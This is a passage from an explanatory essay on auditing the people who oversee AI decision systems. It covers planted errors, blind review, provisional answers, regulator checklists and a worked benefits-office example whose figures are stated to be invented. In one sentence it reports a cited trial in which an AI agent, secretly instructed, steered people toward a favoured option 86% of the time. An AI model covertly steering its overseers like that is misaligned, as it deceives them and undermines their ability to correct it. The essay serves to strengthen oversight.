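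Even a well-designed test probably overstates how much overseers catch, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) makes this point while proposing similar tests for people who approve AI agents' work at AI companies. It also notes that US clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples. If the tests keep people alert, an organisation has a good reason to continue them after the audit ends.

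### Blind review, first answers and questions

Planted errors may differ from the ones the AI system makes. Ghanem suggests checking this by dividing the overseers' miss rate on the system's own errors by their miss rate on independently planted ones. If they miss 60% of the system's errors and 40% of the planted ones, the ratio is 1.5, which may mean that the planted errors were too easy to spot or that the overseers have come to share the system's blind spots.

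The auditor can look for the system's own errors through blind second review. She gives a random sample of approved cases to reviewers who see neither the AI's recommendation nor the overseer's decision. If they find no errors in 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. Careful reviewers also disagree with one another, so at least some files should go to two of them. If those two disagree with each other in 10% of cases, an overseer who disagrees with them in 12% is not unusual.

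Blind review tests an overseer's decisions more than her reasoning. An overseer who approves everything from a system that is right 99% of the time will almost always agree with careful reviewers. To find out what she contributes, the auditor can hide the AI's recommendation in a random selection of cases until she has recorded a provisional answer. The auditor can then measure her accuracy without help and how often she switches to a wrong recommendation after seeing it.

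Ghanem expects people's mistakes to resemble the AI's more closely when they see its verdict first, and describes an experiment that could refute this. The method takes time, and overseers can cheat by typing "approve" before they have read anything. But the auditor can check for this, because careless first answers should be no more accurate than a routine guess.

The auditor can also ask overseers about particular cases. American courts protect senior officials from this kind of questioning, but an employer can reasonably ask a caseworker why she refused a claim last Tuesday. The auditor should show the caseworker the file without the written reasons, then ask which facts decided the case and what change in those facts would have changed her decision. Somebody who reviews 60 cases a day may forget one she considered carefully, so a poor answer about one case proves little. But if she can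 explain most of her approvals and hardly any of her refusals, forgetfulness is a poor explanation.

### What regulators and standards bodies propose

The most detailed official list of this kind is the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). The Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, based the checklist on its 2025 report *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. Institutions can use it to check whether they measure error detection and override frequency, cap each operator's workload, test operators without the system and regularly plant anomalies. The planted anomalies must not harm individuals or the operators' performance. For decisions with legal or other serious effects, more than one person should review each case independently.

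The EDPS designed the checklist for self-assessment, not as a formal test of compliance. The checklist gives sampling 10% of decision logs as an example, but the number of cases matters more than the percentage. A 10% sample of 100 decisions is only 10 cases, which is too few to establish much, while a 10% sample of 50,000 is 5,000 cases, probably more than anyone needs to read. The EDPS also warns that a system is defective if it needs frequent human intervention to work properly, so auditors who find excellent overseers correcting a stream of errors should still report the system as defective.

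*Human review*, part of the audit material from the British regulator, the ICO, tells organisations to log each override with its reasons and give reviewers a manageable caseload. It lists "mystery shopping", which tests reviewers with deliberately misleading information, as an option. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to report how often the people who authorise the most consequential decisions, such as deploying a model, reject deliberately flawed proposals. They found no public test of the human reviewers who work behind these companies' automated monitors.

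Formal standards are less advanced. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the German standards body's edition of a draft European standard. Its part on human oversight has clauses on testing for automation bias and on keeping the people who check biometric matches independent. The public could comment on the draft until 7 October 2026, according to DIN. ISO/IEC's international draft, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), is meant for organisations of all types. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), issued practical recommendations for use until the European standards are ready.

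None of the three detailed proposals, from the EDPS, the ICO and Pistillo and colleagues, sets the share of planted errors an overseer has to catch. A single pass mark for radiologists and hiring managers would make little sense, but without any pass mark an organisation can measure a catch rate of 15% and change nothing. There is also little experience to base a pass mark on. *LAAF* (2026), which distinguishes ceremonial sign-off from review in which the overseer questions the evidence, reports that independent evaluations of oversight have mostly been done under simulated conditions.

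### Where an office differs from a courtroom

In court, the losing side knows its own case well and has a strong reason to look for faults. A routine audit has no such party. The auditor can partly make up for this by sampling cases at random, which reaches people who would never have complained. But a claimant may know something the file doesn't show, such as that the office lost her medical certificate, so the auditor should also speak to some of the people whose cases are sampled.

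The sample must also include cases that no overseer saw. The 2026 study *Beyond accuracy: what AI assurance needs to establish in public services* points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. An office could have excellent reviewers but weak oversight if it sends them only the easy cases.

According to the same study, a public body may both justify and scrutinise its own assessment. An outside auditor has a similar conflict if the office pays her and can replace her with someone more lenient the next year. British airports offer a partial model, because an outside company, QinetiQ, creates and manages the planted images for cabin baggage. A regulator could go further by choosing the auditor, collecting her fee from all the offices it supervises and withholding the list of test cases from their managers. The office would still control the computers that hold the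 logs, a weakness the Chetcuti litigation also exposed. Planted errors help with this because the auditor has her own record of them.

AI can write plausible reasons for the overseer as easily as it writes the recommendation. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, 86% of the time people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been told to favour, so a persuasive explanation might also convince the overseer before she repeats it to the auditor. An audit should therefore give written reasons little weight and rely on tests that good prose does not help the overseer pass, such as planted errors, answers recorded in advance and live questions.

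An overseer could still use a second AI system to find the planted errors. If the only goal is to catch mistakes, this may be sensible, and the office should consider using the second system openly. If the law requires a person's judgment, the auditor needs some test cases that overseers decide without other tools, and she should report those results separately.

The hardest objection to answer is that logging can become surveillance. A system that records every document a caseworker opens also records when she slows down, which a manager could use to punish illness or get rid of a union organiser. Caseworkers who expect this will learn to click through files at an acceptable speed, making the data worthless. ISO/IEC's *AI system logging* (2025), a draft standard, treats both privacy and auditability as requirements. An auditor can collect only opening times and decisions, not keystrokes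 or webcam footage, report results by team, and delete the raw logs after a fixed period.

A drawback of these limits is that team results can hide one person who approves everything. But an office that plants 20 errors per person usually cannot identify her reliably anyway. It would do better to fix workloads and software first, and to investigate an individual only when several kinds of evidence point to her.

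### Auditing a benefits office

Suppose an AI system in a city's benefits office recommends whether to grant or refuse help with rent, and three caseworkers must review each recommendation. In one quarter it recommends 9,000 grants and 3,000 refusals. The office says its reviews are thorough and points out that the caseworkers changed 50 of the refusals. The figures in this example are invented.

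The city's ombudsman appoints the auditors. They focus on refusals, because a wrong one can leave somebody without a home. Before they see any data, they set two standards. The caseworkers should catch at least 60% of planted errors, and no more than 3% of the refusals they approve should be wrong.

The auditors start with the workload. Experienced staff from another city need about 12 minutes to review a refusal properly and six to review a grant, so the quarter's work would take 1,500 hours. The three caseworkers spend half of each day answering the telephone, which leaves them about 675 hours for reviews. No one can read a refusal file and reach the right answer in less than four minutes. According to the logs, the caseworkers spent less than a minute on most refusals and opened the claimant's file for only 900 of the 3,000.

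None of this proves that the refusals were wrong, so the auditors draw a random sample of 200 from the 2,950 refusals that the caseworkers approved. Two outsiders decide each case from the file alone, and a third settles any disagreement. They find that 16, or 8%, were wrong. Nobody in the office had opened the file in 15 of those 16 cases. At that rate, about 236 of the 2,950 refusals would be wrong, with a 95% interval of roughly 140 to 370.

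The auditors also check the 50 overrides and find that 38 were right and 12 were mistakes. The system had therefore wrongly recommended about 274 refusals (236 + 38), and the caseworkers caught 38 of them, or 14%. Allowing for sampling error, the true figure is probably between 9% and 22%. The office cited the 50 overrides as proof of careful review, but caseworkers could make that many and still miss most of the errors.

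During the same quarter, the auditors plant 120 wrong refusals and 120 sound ones, all based on closed cases that other caseworkers have checked. The software prevents any of them from reaching the public. The caseworkers wrongly reject one of the sound refusals. Their results on the wrong ones depend heavily on whether they opened the file:

| | Caught the error | Missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the file | 36 | 4 |
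| Did not open the file | 6 | 74 |

The caseworkers catch 42 of the 120, or 35%, with an interval of about 27% to 44%. The difference between the rows does not prove that opening the file helps, because caseworkers may open it when something already looks odd. But when they do open it, they usually get the right answer, which counts against the idea that they lack the skill.

The caseworkers missed 86% of the system's own errors and 65% of the planted ones, a ratio of about 1.3. Omissions from the AI's summaries may explain the difference. In most of the 16 wrong refusals, the summary had left out a document showing that the claimant cared for a disabled relative, and somebody who read only the summary could not have known that the document existed.

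Finally, the auditors ask the caseworkers about 30 refusals from the previous two days. For 19 of them, the caseworkers cannot name any fact that was not in the AI's summary. One caseworker says she opens the file "if the summary looks funny" and has no time to do more with the telephone ringing. The auditors record this as a fault in how the office is run. They do not rank the three caseworkers, because each saw only 40 planted errors.

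The office fails both standards. The auditors find that it has not shown meaningful human involvement in the 2,100 refusals for which nobody opened a file. They advise it to take caseworkers off the telephone during reviews, hide the AI's recommendation on refusals until the caseworker has recorded her own answer, and repeat the planted errors in six months. They also advise it to decide those 2,100 cases again, which would take 420 hours at 12 minutes each and would probably reverse about 220 of the refusals.
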